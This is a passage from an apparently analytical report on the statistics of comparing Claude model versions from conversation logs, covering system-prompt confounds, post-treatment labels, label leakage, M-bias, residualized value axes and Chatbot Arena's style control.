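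If Opus 4.7 users have chat histories from Opus 4.6, and those histories shift 4.7's behavior a fraction π of the way towards 4.6's, the measured gap between the two models is (1 − π) times the true gap. With π = 0.25, a true gap of 0.40 would appear as 0.30. The fraction for Claude.ai in May 2026 was probably smaller than in these experiments, because until July Claude's memory was a daily summary of past chats, although the model could also search the chats themselves.

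### What changes along with the weights

Even with identical users, a comparison of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on Claude.ai would reflect differences in their system prompts as well as their weights. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) compares the prompts that Anthropic publishes for the two versions. The new prompt tells Claude to keep its responses concise, to attempt a task before asking about minor details, and to treat every later request with extreme caution once it has refused one over child safety. It forbids precise diet and exercise figures for users who show signs of disordered eating. It also allows Claude to give a nuanced answer on a contested issue when asked for a one-word answer.

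Several of these are directly relevant to Anthropic's value axes. The rules on child safety and eating disorders push towards caution. Opus 4.7 does lean 0.24 towards caution, but those subjects are probably too rare to account for much of that. The instruction to be concise pushes towards brevity, yet Opus 4.7 leans 0.23 towards depth, so on that axis the weights may differ by more than the difference measured in the logs.

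To separate the two influences, let Y(w, s) be the average score with weights w inside a surrounding system s. The difference in the logs is then

Y(4.7, new) − Y(4.6, old) = [Y(4.7, new) − Y(4.6, new)] + [Y(4.6, new) − Y(4.6, old)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the weights under the new prompt, and the second is the effect of changing the prompt with the old weights. Both require Y(4.6, new), the outcome for the old weights with the new prompt. If each version always runs with its own prompt, that combination never occurs in the logs. This is the overlap problem again, and sampling both versions in the same week doesn't solve it.

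A developer can create the missing combination in a test, as Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes. On April 16, alongside Opus 4.7, the company added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that capped the length of replies. After complaints about quality, its engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the line on April 20.

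Two other changes in the same period altered behaviour without changing the weights. The lower default for reasoning, in force from March 4 to April 7, made Claude Code seem less intelligent to users. From March 26 to April 10, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Staff at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic had fixed all of this before the values study, and none of it affected ordinary chat. But someone comparing Opus 4.6 with its predecessor in Claude Code's March logs would have wrongly attributed the effects of a setting and a bug to the weights. Even after the fix, Claude Code used a higher default level of reasoning for Opus 4.7 than for other models.

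The same version name can refer to different systems. OpenAI changed the response style of GPT-5.2 Instant on February 10, 2026, but kept the name. Some products also route each request to whichever model suits its difficulty or cost, so the name the user sees may cover several sets of weights.

The product around the model can matter as much as any of these differences. In its June report, Anthropic used a classifier to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much Claude decided for itself. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork conversations, and 0.26 points higher when both used Sonnet. The median blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in chat and Cowork but a single human prompt in Claude Code. Anthropic concludes that the product is probably more important than the model. The Sonnet comparison holds the class of model fixed, but people who write blog posts in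 a programming tool are an unusual group, so differences between users may explain some of the 0.26-point gap.

A difference found in logs could come from any part of the deployed system, so attributing it to training requires evidence about the other parts.

### How far the setting alone can move measured values

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested how a model's choices change when its weights stay fixed and only the setting changes. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, made a long series of choices between two options. Each choice appeared on its own (the "neutral" setting) or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The model reasoned briefly within that setting and then had to pick one option.

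In the first set of choices, the models compared 15 countries on six questions, such as which of two countries has cooler people or is more democratic. For each question, every pair of countries appeared 20 times in each order and setting, for a total of 126,000 prompts per model. The researchers tested whether each model's choices on each question differed between pairs of settings, and found differences in 37% of the 300 comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices differed most often, in 33 of 60 comparisons, and those of Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, differed least often, in 15.

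For Llama-3.3-70B, the setting mattered in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%). Because some variation is inevitable, Trhlik and colleagues ran two checks on the same model. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning made a detectable difference in 10% of comparisons. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, made a detectable difference in 5%, about the rate expected by chance with this test.

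The second set asked the models to choose between 50 outcomes, such as saving a life in a given region, receiving a sum of money or preventing an AI from being shut down. The broad order was similar across settings, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of settings. Trhlik and colleagues also calculated how much of one outcome a model would trade for another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. This ratio exaggerates the differences between settings, because the highest of five noisy estimates will always exceed the lowest and the ratio grows very large when an outcome's value is close to zero. The typical difference between two settings was a factor of 1.55.

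Forced choices also differ greatly from ordinary chat. The setting here was a writing task, which an analyst of real logs could partly adjust for by using task labels. A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to Anthropic's study. Nine models each wrote 2,500 free-form texts on 100 topics in the same five settings, and the researchers scored the texts for emotions and personality traits. The scores differed by a median of only 0.3 percentage points, but the order of the models changed from one setting to another, with an average agreement of 0.66 on a scale where 1 means the same order every time. When the differences between models are small, as they are in the values study, a change in the mix of settings could change which model looks warmest.

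## Which conversation measures the model itself can change

Logs contain little information about users, so analysts usually adjust for labels drawn from the conversation. But the model wrote much of that conversation, and the user wrote every message after their first in response to the model.

A label is a post-treatment variable if it could have come out differently had the other model answered the same first message. The table shows the result of this test for eight common measures, where the outcome is the values expressed in the replies and the analyst wants the total effect of changing the model.

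| Measure | When its value settles | Text the label comes from | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task in the first message | Before the first reply | First user message | Confounder |
| Task of the whole conversation | At the end | Usually the whole transcript | Mixture: the original request is a confounder, and requests that the replies prompted are mediators |
| Topic | At the end | Usually the whole transcript | The same mixture, sometimes with part of the outcome added |
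| User-expressed values | At the end | Usually the whole transcript | Mixture of confounder and mediator, plus part of the outcome if the labeller confuses the two speakers |
| User sentiment | With each user message | The user messages chosen | Confounder in the first message, mediator in later ones |
| Number of turns | At the end | None (a simple count) | Mixture: depends on the user's needs and on the replies |
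| Reply length | With each reply | The replies | Part of the outcome |
| Whether the model supported or resisted the user | At the end | Usually the whole transcript | Part of the outcome |

### Tasks, topics and turns

The task in the first message is the safest of the eight measures, but some first messages don't state a task. Huang and colleagues tried out their labelling prompts on a few conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. One of these conversations opens with "hello world", so a label based on the first message would have recorded a greeting, when the user actually wanted shorter product titles for an online shop.

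Huang and colleagues avoided that problem by giving their labeller the whole transcript, but by the end of a conversation, the user may be pursuing a task that the model proposed. Anthropic lists suggesting next steps among the behaviours that distinguish Opus 4.7 from the other two models in the values study. For example, users might ask for comments on a cover letter, and Opus 4.7 might offer to rehearse the interview as well. If some accept, the labeller labels their conversations as interview practice. The other models' conversations in that category come mostly from people who wanted interview practice from the start, so the analyst is comparing people who made different requests.

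Topic labels can also describe the model's performance. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) includes a prompt for stating a conversation's overall topic in one sentence, with three sample answers. In one, the user wanted to fix a dishwasher and it "took several attempts to get the right answer". In another, the user asked how to make anthrax and the AI system refused. If an analyst groups conversations by sentences like these, refused requests may end up in different groups from answered ones. Comparing models within each group would then hide any difference in how often they refuse, which is a large part of what an analyst studying caution wants to know. This prompt comes from a study of emotional conversations, and the values study may have used a narrower one.

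Longer conversations give a value more chances to appear, which is a reason to adjust for the number of turns. If each reply has a 10% chance of offering comfort, a present-or-absent label will be "present" for 27% of conversations with three replies and 65% of those with ten. But a count of turns does not show whether the user's needs or the model's behavior determined the length. Some users need ten replies whichever model they use, and for them length is a confounder. Others stay because the model kept suggesting things to do, or leave because it refused, as Kireyev's data suggest.

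Reply length is simpler to classify, because the model produces it. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 150 people start a chat about a personal dilemma with an identical message. The median first reply was 191 words from Claude, 151 from ChatGPT and 87 from Gemini. Comparing only replies of equal length would remove much of the difference that a depth-versus-brevity axis is meant to measure. For warmth, it would change the question to whether one model is warmer than another in the same number of words. That may interest a developer, but users receive the replies at their actual length.

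Whether the model supported or resisted the user is also the model's own behaviour. Huang and colleagues' labeller assigned each conversation to one of seven categories, and a refusal at any point counted as strong resistance. By that measure, Claude 3 Opus strongly resisted users in 9.5% of conversations and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 3.0%. Huang and colleagues report these rates as findings. An analyst who instead adjusted for the category would compare the models' caution only among conversations where they had been about equally cautious.

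### Values the user brings and values the replies draw out

User-expressed values are harder to handle because the label covers both attitudes users already had and statements prompted by the model's replies. Comparisons need to adjust for only the first.

Suppose a user asks whether to lend their brother $5,000 for the second time. Model A replies that this is a hard position and asks how the user would feel about saying no. The user answers that they would feel awful, because family comes first. Model B instead asks whether the brother repaid the first loan. The same user answers that he still owes half of it, and that any new loan has to be fair to both of them. A labeller would record the user's value as family loyalty in the first conversation and fairness in the second. Both answers are sincere, because people hold many values and mention the ones that a question brings to mind.

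Model A now responds to the remark about family with more sympathy, while model B drafts a repayment schedule. The two conversations differ more in warmth than they did after the first reply, and the choice of model caused the whole difference.

An analyst who adjusts for user-expressed values will compare A's conversation with conversations in which B's users also put family first. Those users brought up family even though B had asked about money, so they probably care more about it than A's users do, and they may well get warmer replies. The adjustment therefore removes the warmth that came from A's question, and it compares A's ordinary users with the B users who care most about family. In this example, both errors make the models look more alike than they are.

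A label that records only whether a value appears somewhere in a conversation cannot show whether the user raised it unprompted or the model's questions drew it out. Suppose models A and B have users with identical attitudes, and 20% of each model's users say in their first message that family comes first. Of the remaining 80%, half of A's users and a quarter of B's say the same in response to the model's questions. The label would then appear in 20 + 40 = 60% of A's conversations and 20 + 20 = 40% of B's, making the users seem different. Matching on the label would also create a difference between groups that started out the same, because a third of A's labelled users mentioned family loyalty in their first message, compared with half of B's.

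The message about the brother contains no explicit value, although a reader could guess a good deal about the user's attitudes from it. A labeller limited to explicit statements misses these, and in the 2025 study it found no user values in more than half of conversations. Counting only explicit statements also makes the label depend more on the model, because users are more likely to state a value when the model's reply invites them to.

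The 2025 data contain a hint of this. The labeller that judged support and resistance also recorded when a user had expressed no clear values, which happened in 35.7% of conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 19.1% of those with Claude 3 Opus. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to tasks, since people used Opus more for essays and fiction, and comparisons within a task mostly support this explanation. In creative writing, the figures were 12.1% for the general sample, which is mostly 3.5 Sonnet, and 8.0% for Opus. In software development, they were 70.3% and 63.4%. The remaining gaps of four and seven percentage points could come from finer differences in what people asked for, or from Opus leading users to express more of their values.

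A label based on the first message alone would avoid the mixture, but it would miss even more of the user's attitude.

### Do replies really change what users say?

For a user's later statements to act as a mediator, the model's replies must affect the statements, and the statements must affect later replies.

The randomized study by Rahman and colleagues is the best evidence that replies can affect users' values. They asked 200 adults in the United States to write advice on three real dilemmas and to fill in a questionnaire about their own values after each. Each dilemma set someone's personal interests against their ties to other people. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude (Sonnet 4.6) or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers instructed the models to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The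 other 50 participants instead read a fixed text about the dilemma that AI models had written.

Afterwards, the people who had chatted gave more weight to values such as ambition and independence, relative to values such as tradition and concern for others. Their shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points larger on a six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) than the shift in the group that only read. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared. The study suggests that a conversation can temporarily change which values a person puts first. A label covering a single conversation would not distinguish a temporary change from a lasting one.

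The participants also borrowed their model's language. Rahman and colleagues compared each person's written advice with the replies that person had received, and with replies the same model had given someone else about the same dilemma. The share of distinct content words that the advice had in common with the replies was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for the person's own chat. A labeller looking for values in that advice would partly be labelling words that came from the model.

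But the questionnaire and the advice came after the chat, so the study did not measure what people typed during it. The people who chatted also spent about four minutes longer on the dilemma, and some of the shift may come from the extra thinking. Most importantly for comparing models, the three models had similar effects. The largest difference between them was 0.12 points, and the study was too small to reliably detect a difference below about 0.37. If two models shift their users' values in the same way, the values users express shift equally in both logs, and adjusting for those values does little harm to the comparison. Adjusting is harmful when the models influence users differently, and nobody has measured whether Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 do.

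Chatbots that differ more do seem to lead people to speak differently. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people talked with a chatbot that either reinforced or opposed their opinion, then discussed the topic with another person. Expressions of agreement made up 49% of that discussion after the reinforcing chatbot and 31% after the opposing one. The researchers designed the chatbots to take opposite stances, so the gap between two versions of Claude is probably much smaller.

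Anthropic's 2025 study of emotional uses of Claude looked for changes within real conversations, drawing on about 4.5 million from two weeks in April. For coaching, counselling, companionship and interpersonal advice conversations with at least six user messages, it compared the sentiment of the first three user messages with that of the last three, on a scale from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). Sentiment most often stayed the same, and large swings in either direction were uncommon. The average conversation ended slightly more positively than it began.

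Claude's replies may have caused the small improvement, but people may also feel better simply from writing about a problem, and users who felt worse may have left before their sixth message. The baseline is also the first three messages, two of which already follow a reply, so it includes most of the change if users react to the first reply and then stay at the same level. The study did not compare models either. Still, the narrow spread of the changes suggests that sentiment is less of a problem than user-expressed values. If most users' sentiment barely moves, a label from late in the conversation is close to one from the first message.

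Experiments with simulated users give some reason to think that users can be hard to influence. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) generated 23,400 conversations in which one language model played the user and another the assistant. They measured how often the user's messages treated the assistant as having a mind, for instance by asking what it thinks. Instructing the assistant to be sycophantic, or to encourage the user's independence, barely changed how often this happened. Changing the description of the user had a much larger effect. Describing the user as anxious about attachment raised the share of such messages by 13.4 percentage points.

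If real users behaved like this, a whole-conversation label would mostly reflect who the user was, and adjusting for it would be fairly safe. But a simulated user's character is written into its instructions for the entire conversation, which may make it more consistent than a person. The results also depended on which model played the user. And treating a chatbot as having a mind differs from stating a value, so the finding may not carry over to the labels in the values study.

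There is clearer evidence for the other half of the mechanism, that users' statements affect later replies. In the same simulations, making the user neurotic raised the share of assistant messages that described the user's state of mind by 7.7 percentage points. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) tested values directly in *Model vs. User*. In each of ten scenarios, a simulated user started with a fixed first message and pushed three open-weight models towards one of two opposing values, such as self-direction or security, over ten turns. They estimated the values from the models' internal activity with a linear probe, a simple formula trained on texts that people had labelled for values.

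When only the user was pushing, the models tended to follow. In one of the most striking cases, the assistant was instructed to favour self-direction while the user pushed for security. Qwen3-14B's first reply, written before the push began, scored 2.10 towards self-direction. From the second reply on, its score stayed between 0.1 and 0.4. The user did not always prevail, though. When the assistant and user had opposing instructions, the side that matched the model's original leaning won in 39 of 48 cases.

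Liscio and colleagues used a single model to play every user and did not check the probe against human judgments. They caution that their results are not evidence of how real users would be affected. They did not measure whether the assistant changed the user's values, but their experiment does show why an analyst can't simply ignore what users say.

### When the labeller credits the user with the model's values

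So far, the labels have correctly recorded what users said, but a labeller that reads the model's replies can attribute the model's statements to the user. Suppose model A tells the user with the brother, "Your family clearly means a lot to you," and the user answers, "Thanks, I'll think about it." The labeller may record family loyalty as the user's value, although only the model mentioned it. This error is called label leakage, because information about the model's replies gets into a label that is supposed to describe the user.

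Leakage can distort a comparison more than real influence does. When a user picks up a value from the model, the label at least describes the user. A leaked label copies the outcome, so adjusting for it hides the difference the analyst wants to measure. Leakage can also affect conversations with only one user message. The user wrote that message before the model replied, so the reply can't affect a correct label, but a labeller that has read the reply can still get the label wrong.

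As precautions, Huang and colleagues limited the labeller to explicit statements and instructed it to ignore text that users had only pasted in for editing. It found no user values in a large share of conversations, which suggests that it mostly followed these instructions. But the chatbot's replies still influenced how the labeller interpreted users. In another WildChat example, a user asks a chatbot to prove that currency trading is forbidden in Islam. The chatbot doesn't take a side, and the user insists. The labeller records "religious conviction" and cites the user's correction of the chatbot's more nuanced answer as part of the evidence. That label is sensible, but the user would have had nothing to correct if the chatbot had been more compliant.

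Leakage may also contribute to the close match between users' values and Claude's. When the labeller found that a user valued professionalism, it found the same value in Claude's replies 69.1% of the time, compared with 22.9% across all conversations. One side may have echoed the other, or the labeller may have detected professionalism in the conversation and assigned it to both. The published figures can't distinguish these explanations.

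Human reviewers agreed with the labels for user values in 93.8% of the 80 conversations they checked. This suggests that the labels are generally accurate, but it is weaker evidence against leakage from the model's replies. Random errors would only make the covariate a little noisier, while errors that tend to follow the replies would be more common for whichever model expresses a value more often.

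Hiding the replies from the labeller prevents leakage. Anthropic's prompt for rating sentiment, for example, contains only the text to be rated. But many messages, such as "yes, exactly", make little sense alone. The labeller that Yan and colleagues used saw each message together with the one before it, which provides some context but brings back part of the risk of leakage. Hiding the replies also doesn't remove the model's real influence on what users write. The user who told model A that family comes first would still get the label, because they did write those words.

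### Why an early measurement can still mislead

Measuring earlier leaves less time for the model to influence the user. *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (2020) makes a similar point about conversations in general, where each participant keeps reacting to the other. Using only the start of a conversation reduces the resulting bias but doesn't remove it. For chatbots, the natural cutoff is the first reply, because that reply can't affect anything recorded before it.

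Even so, adjusting for a covariate recorded before the first reply can make identical models look different if the covariate is a collider. Suppose half of a company's users love new technology, half like talking about their feelings, and the two traits are unrelated. The users who join the company's feedback programme are those with at least one of these traits. The technology lovers all use the new model, and everyone else uses the old one. Both models average 8 for warmth with people who talk about their feelings and 6 with people who don't.

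Across all users, both models average 7, which correctly shows no difference. The analyst then adjusts for membership in the programme. Half of the members who use the new model talk about their feelings, so this group still averages 7. The members who use the old model don't love technology, so they must have joined because they like talking about their feelings, and they average 8. Non-members all use the old model, so they can't be used to compare the two. After adjustment, the new model appears one point colder, even though every user joined the programme before the conversation began.

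Statisticians call this M-bias, after the shape of the causal diagram. It requires one trait to affect both membership and the choice of model, and the other trait to affect both membership and warmth. The example makes all four links very strong. In a simple linear model, the bias is roughly the product of the four, so it shrinks quickly when they are weaker. If each link is a correlation of 0.3 and the two models have equal numbers of users, the false gap is under 0.02 standard deviations, compared with the measured gap of 0.38 between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on deference and caution. The risk is a reason to leave out covariates like programme membership, which affect neither the choice of model nor the replies, but a poor reason to leave out the task in the first message, which directly affects the reply.

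## How adjusting for the model's own effects distorts the estimate

M-bias is usually small, but adjusting for something the model influences can cause much larger errors, even in an experiment that randomly assigns users to models. The errors are easiest to see there, because the two groups start out alike, so an unadjusted comparison of their averages gives the right answer.

### Two errors in one regression

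Say a coin toss gives each user model A (T = 1) or model B (T = 0). After the first reply, a labeller scores how much the user confides (M). The outcome Y is the warmth of the replies that follow, and U is the user's openness, which nobody records. If the relationships are linear, two equations describe the experiment:

M = δT + κU + e

Y = τT + βM + γU + noise

In the first equation, δ is the extra confiding that model A causes, κ is how much each unit of openness adds to confiding, and e covers everything else. In the second, τ is how much warmer A is than the other model towards users who confide equally, β is the warmth that confiding adds in either model, and γ is the further warmth that open users receive at the same level of confiding. Openness can affect a model's replies only through what the user writes, so γ must come from text that M doesn't capture, such as the first message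 or the user's phrasing.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives a total effect of τ + βδ. The coin toss makes average openness equal in the two groups, so the unadjusted difference in average warmth estimates the total effect without bias.

Now the analyst adds M to the regression. U isn't in the data, so the regression in effect estimates it from M and T. The best linear estimate is λ(M − δT), where

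λ = κ·var(U) / (κ²·var(U) + var(e))

M − δT is the confiding that the choice of model didn't cause, and λ is how much openness each unit of it indicates. Putting this estimate in place of U turns the second equation into

Y = (τ − γλδ)T + (β + γλ)M + noise

The adjusted difference between the models is therefore τ − γλδ.

If τ = 0.10, β = 0.30, δ = 0.50, γ = 0.60 and κ = 1, and both variances equal 1, then λ is 0.5. The total effect is 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.25, and the direct effect is 0.10. The adjusted estimate is 0.10 − 0.60 × 0.5 × 0.50 = −0.05. Model A is warmer than model B by either definition, but the regression makes it look colder. A larger sample would narrow the confidence interval around −0.05 without removing the bias.

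Adjusting for M removes the path through it, which is the extra warmth that A's users receive because they confide more. This lowers the estimate from 0.25 to 0.10 and accounts for half of the 0.30 error.

The other half comes from comparing different kinds of people. Model A adds 0.50 to everyone's confiding, so a user who reaches a given level with A was 0.50 less inclined to confide to begin with than a user who reaches it with B. On average, lower openness accounts for half of that difference. At equal M, A's users are therefore 0.25 less open than B's, which lowers the estimate for A by another 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15.

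A δ of 0.50 is a strong influence on users, about 0.35 standard deviations of M with the variances above. In the randomized trial by Rahman and colleagues, the largest difference between chatbots in their effect on users' values was only about 0.14 standard deviations, which corresponds to a δ of 0.20, and it could have been due to chance. With that δ, the total effect would be 0.16 and the adjusted estimate 0.04, so the adjustment would still hide three quarters of the difference.

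### When the adjusted estimate is too high

The adjusted estimate equals the total effect minus δ(β + γλ), where δ is the model's effect on M and β + γλ is the regression's coefficient on M. The table changes one parameter of the example at a time.

| Change | Total effect | Direct effect | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| γ = 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| δ = −0.50 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
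| β = −0.50 | −0.15 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| γ = −0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| γ = −1.00 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The estimate is higher than the total effect when δ and β + γλ have opposite signs. δ could be negative if model A reassured people so quickly that they stopped confiding. β is plausibly negative when the outcome is caution instead of warmth. If A's warnings lead users to insist on their own judgment, and insistence makes either model back down, then adjusting for insistence hides how often A backs down.

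A negative γ could arise if M partly reflected how serious the user's trouble is. People in serious trouble may confide more, while models answer them more soberly. At γ = −0.60, the two errors happen to cancel and the adjusted estimate is exactly right, but at γ = −1.00 it is too high.

For an analyst who wants the direct effect, the only error is the second one, −γλδ. It is positive when γκ and δ have opposite signs, and zero when γ is zero.

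Nobody has published values of these parameters for the Claude models. For warmth, an underestimate seems more likely, because warm replies probably encourage users to confide, and users who confide get warmer replies. If so, adjusting for values that users express late in a conversation would make the models look more alike than they are. The direction of the error is much harder to guess for caution.

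### When the label copies the outcome

Label leakage, where the labeller credits the user with something the model said, needs a separate calculation because the user plays no part in it. Let D be the true difference in warmth between the models, and let the supposed user label be

L = 0.5Y + noise

with the noise and the warmth within each model both having variance 1. Within a model, the covariance of Y and L is 0.5 and the variance of L is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, so the regression gives L a coefficient of 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4. The models differ by 0.5D on the label. The regression therefore attributes 0.4 × 0.5D = 0.2D to the users, and the estimated difference between the models shrinks to 80% of its true size.

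If the label contains c times the outcome plus noise, the share of the difference that remains after adjustment is var(noise) / (var(noise) + c²·var(Y)), with var(Y) measured within each model. When the two variances are equal, half of the difference remains at c = 1 and a fifth at c = 2. Unlike adjusting for a mediator, adjusting for a label with this kind of leakage can't reverse the sign of a difference or create one between identical models.

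The shrinkage looks smaller when results are reported in standard deviations, because adjusting for L also removes a fifth of the variance in warmth within each model, which makes the standard deviation smaller. Measured in these smaller standard deviations, the difference is 0.8 / √0.8, or about 89% of its original size. If leakage this strong were the only problem with Anthropic's gap of 0.38 between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the true gap would be about 0.42.

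### How residualizing can change the axes

In both calculations, the analyst has already decided what to measure. But Anthropic derived its axes after applying its controls, so a flawed control could affect the axes as well as the models' positions on them.

Dimensionality reduction usually finds the directions in which conversations vary most, and subtracting predictions changes those directions. Suppose warmth-related values have a combined variance of 3 and caution-related values have a combined variance of 2. The user labels predict half of the variance in warmth and a tenth of the variance in caution, perhaps because users and models echo each other's warmth more than each other's caution. The residual variances are 1.5 and 1.8, so caution replaces warmth as the main way conversations differ.

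The subtraction is reasonable if users already held these attitudes before the conversation, but if the model's replies prompted the users' statements, it removes some of the model's behaviour before anyone looks for patterns in it.

Residualizing can make two unrelated traits look negatively correlated. Suppose encouraging replies and rigorous replies both lead users to say they want to do the job properly, which the labeller records as conscientiousness. Encouragement and rigor are uncorrelated, each with variance 1, and the label is half their sum plus noise with variance 1. After the analyst subtracts what the label predicts from each trait, the two have a correlation of −0.20. This happens because the label is a collider, meaning that both traits affect it. When users sound conscientious and the replies weren't encouraging, the replies were probably rigorous.

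Before the subtraction, conversations varied equally in every direction. Afterwards, the variance was still 1 along the contrast between encouragement and rigor, but only 0.67 along their sum. The first axis would therefore be "encouragement vs. rigor", an opposition that the adjustment created. A new model that increased both equally would not move along this axis.

There is no evidence that Anthropic's Warmth vs. Rigor axis arose this way, and a trade-off between praising a plan and checking it is plausible. Recomputing the axes without the user labels would resolve most of the doubt. If warmth and rigor still fall at opposite ends of an axis, the adjustment did not create the opposition.

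### A common mistake in randomized experiments

Researchers make this error often, even in experiments designed to avoid bias. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 experimental articles published between 2012 and 2014 in three leading political science journals. In 35 of them (46.7%), the analysis conditioned on a variable that the treatment could have affected. Sixteen articles adjusted for such a variable, 11 used one to decide which cases to keep, and eight did both. Nine of the 75 conditioned on a variable that the article itself showed was affected by the treatment.

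They derive the same second error as in the regression above, a difference in U between groups with the same M. When neither the treatment nor the covariate affects the outcome (τ = β = 0), adjusting for the covariate still produces a false effect of −γλδ, even though the adjustment looks harmless. With the numbers used here, that effect is −0.15.

They also ran an experiment to see how large the problem could be. In April 2017 they recruited 1,234 people online and showed them a short biography of Allison Eid, a judge on Colorado's supreme court. A randomly chosen group also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. Reading this lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.214 points on a four-point scale.

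A reviewer might ask whether people were reacting to Trump or to what his interest suggested about Eid's politics. Montgomery and colleagues imitated the usual response by adjusting for the distance between a person's own ideology and the ideology they attributed to Eid, which the survey had asked about after the biography. The estimate fell to −0.057 and was no longer statistically significant. The mention of Trump seemed to raise support by 0.257 points among people who placed themselves within one point of Eid and to lower it by 0.460 points among everyone else.

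The mention of Trump had made people see Eid as more conservative. People who felt ideologically close to her after reading it were therefore more conservative themselves than people who felt close to her without reading it, with average self-ratings of 4.6 and 3.7 on a seven-point scale. Adjusting for ideological distance also nearly eliminated the main result, changing the estimate by 0.157. The regression coefficient was −0.207 per point of distance, so the formula for the adjusted estimate implies that the mention increased the average distance by about 0.76 points.

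The effect on published results can be less dramatic. Montgomery and colleagues reanalyzed a laboratory game by Dickson, Gordon and Huber, in which an authority could penalize players for not paying into a common pot, and other players could help or hinder it. One treatment hid how much each player had paid. When the authority earned a fixed salary, the estimated effect of this treatment on players' support was −0.575, not distinguishable from zero. The original analysis adjusted for behaviour earlier in the game and dropped cases in which the authority had targeted someone who did pay, which gave a statistically significant estimate of −0.719. The adjustment alone gave −0.529, so most of the change came from dropping cases.

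### When users also differ from the start

Montgomery and colleagues advise against conditioning on post-treatment variables, but they had experiments in mind, and conversation logs are not experiments. They trace the technical literature back at least to Rosenbaum's *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable* (1984) ("concomitant variable" is an older term for a covariate). Rosenbaum was less categorical about observational studies, writing that "no single course of action is appropriate" for all of them. Adjusting only for variables measured before the treatment can leave bias, and so can adding variables measured after it.

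Suppose the users in the example choose their model freely instead of being assigned one by coin toss, and model A's users are on average α units more open than B's. The unadjusted difference is then too high by (γ + βκ)α = 0.9α, because open people get warmer replies from either model. The adjusted estimate becomes −0.05 + 0.3α.

The true total effect is 0.25. If α is 0.1, the unadjusted estimate is 0.34 and the adjusted one is −0.02, so leaving M out is much better. If α is 0.5, the unadjusted estimate is 0.70 and the adjusted one is 0.10. Adjusting then gives the smaller error, because M now partly measures the openness that users brought with them. The two errors are equally large when α is 0.25.

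So controlling for whole-conversation labels probably helps when the users of two models differ a lot and the models influence their users in similar ways. Users of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 may differ less from each other than from Sonnet's users. If so, the same control could improve the comparison with Sonnet but worsen the comparison between the two Opus versions. A label taken from the first message would be better in both cases, because it captures some of α without any of δ.

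An analyst might check for this danger by testing whether users express the same values with both models. Montgomery and colleagues warn that failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. This is much less of a concern with random assignment and 100,000 conversations per model, since the analyst could measure an average difference in M to within about 0.01 standard deviations.

In ordinary logs the check fails for a different reason, which is that differences between the models' users can cancel out the model's effect on confiding. Suppose A's users are 0.5 units less open than B's, but A leads them to confide 0.5 units more than B would. Average confiding is then the same for both models, so the check finds nothing. Yet the adjusted and unadjusted estimates are both −0.20, while the total effect is +0.25.

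### Controlling for style in Chatbot Arena

Some analysts adjust for the model's own behaviour on purpose. The best-known case is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where people submit a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Both models answer the same prompt, so differences between users can't favour either model, as they can in ordinary logs.

Arena turns the votes into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength s and predicts the chance that A beats B from the difference s_A − s_B. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added the style of the two answers to the prediction:

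P(A wins) = σ(s_A − s_B + w·z)

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability, z describes how the two answers differ in style, and w holds the weight of each style feature. The features are length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. Arena calculates the relative difference in each feature, (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B), and then puts these differences on a common scale. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

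Length mattered most, with a weight of 0.249. No other feature's weight exceeded 0.031. With style controlled, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

Li and colleagues call length a confounder, though they add that the definition is partly a matter of interpretation. In this report's terms, length is a mediator, because the model determines the length and the length affects the vote. The unadjusted score measures the total effect, or how much people like the answers they actually get. The style-controlled score is meant to estimate a direct effect, or how much people would prefer one model if both wrote answers of the same length and format. The direct effect is worth estimating because a developer can change an answer's length with one line in a system prompt, and a ranking that rewards padding gives every developer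 a reason to pad.

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the style-controlled version has been the default view since May 2025. But in August 2025, Arena made the ordinary score the default for models that search the web because style affected those votes differently, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

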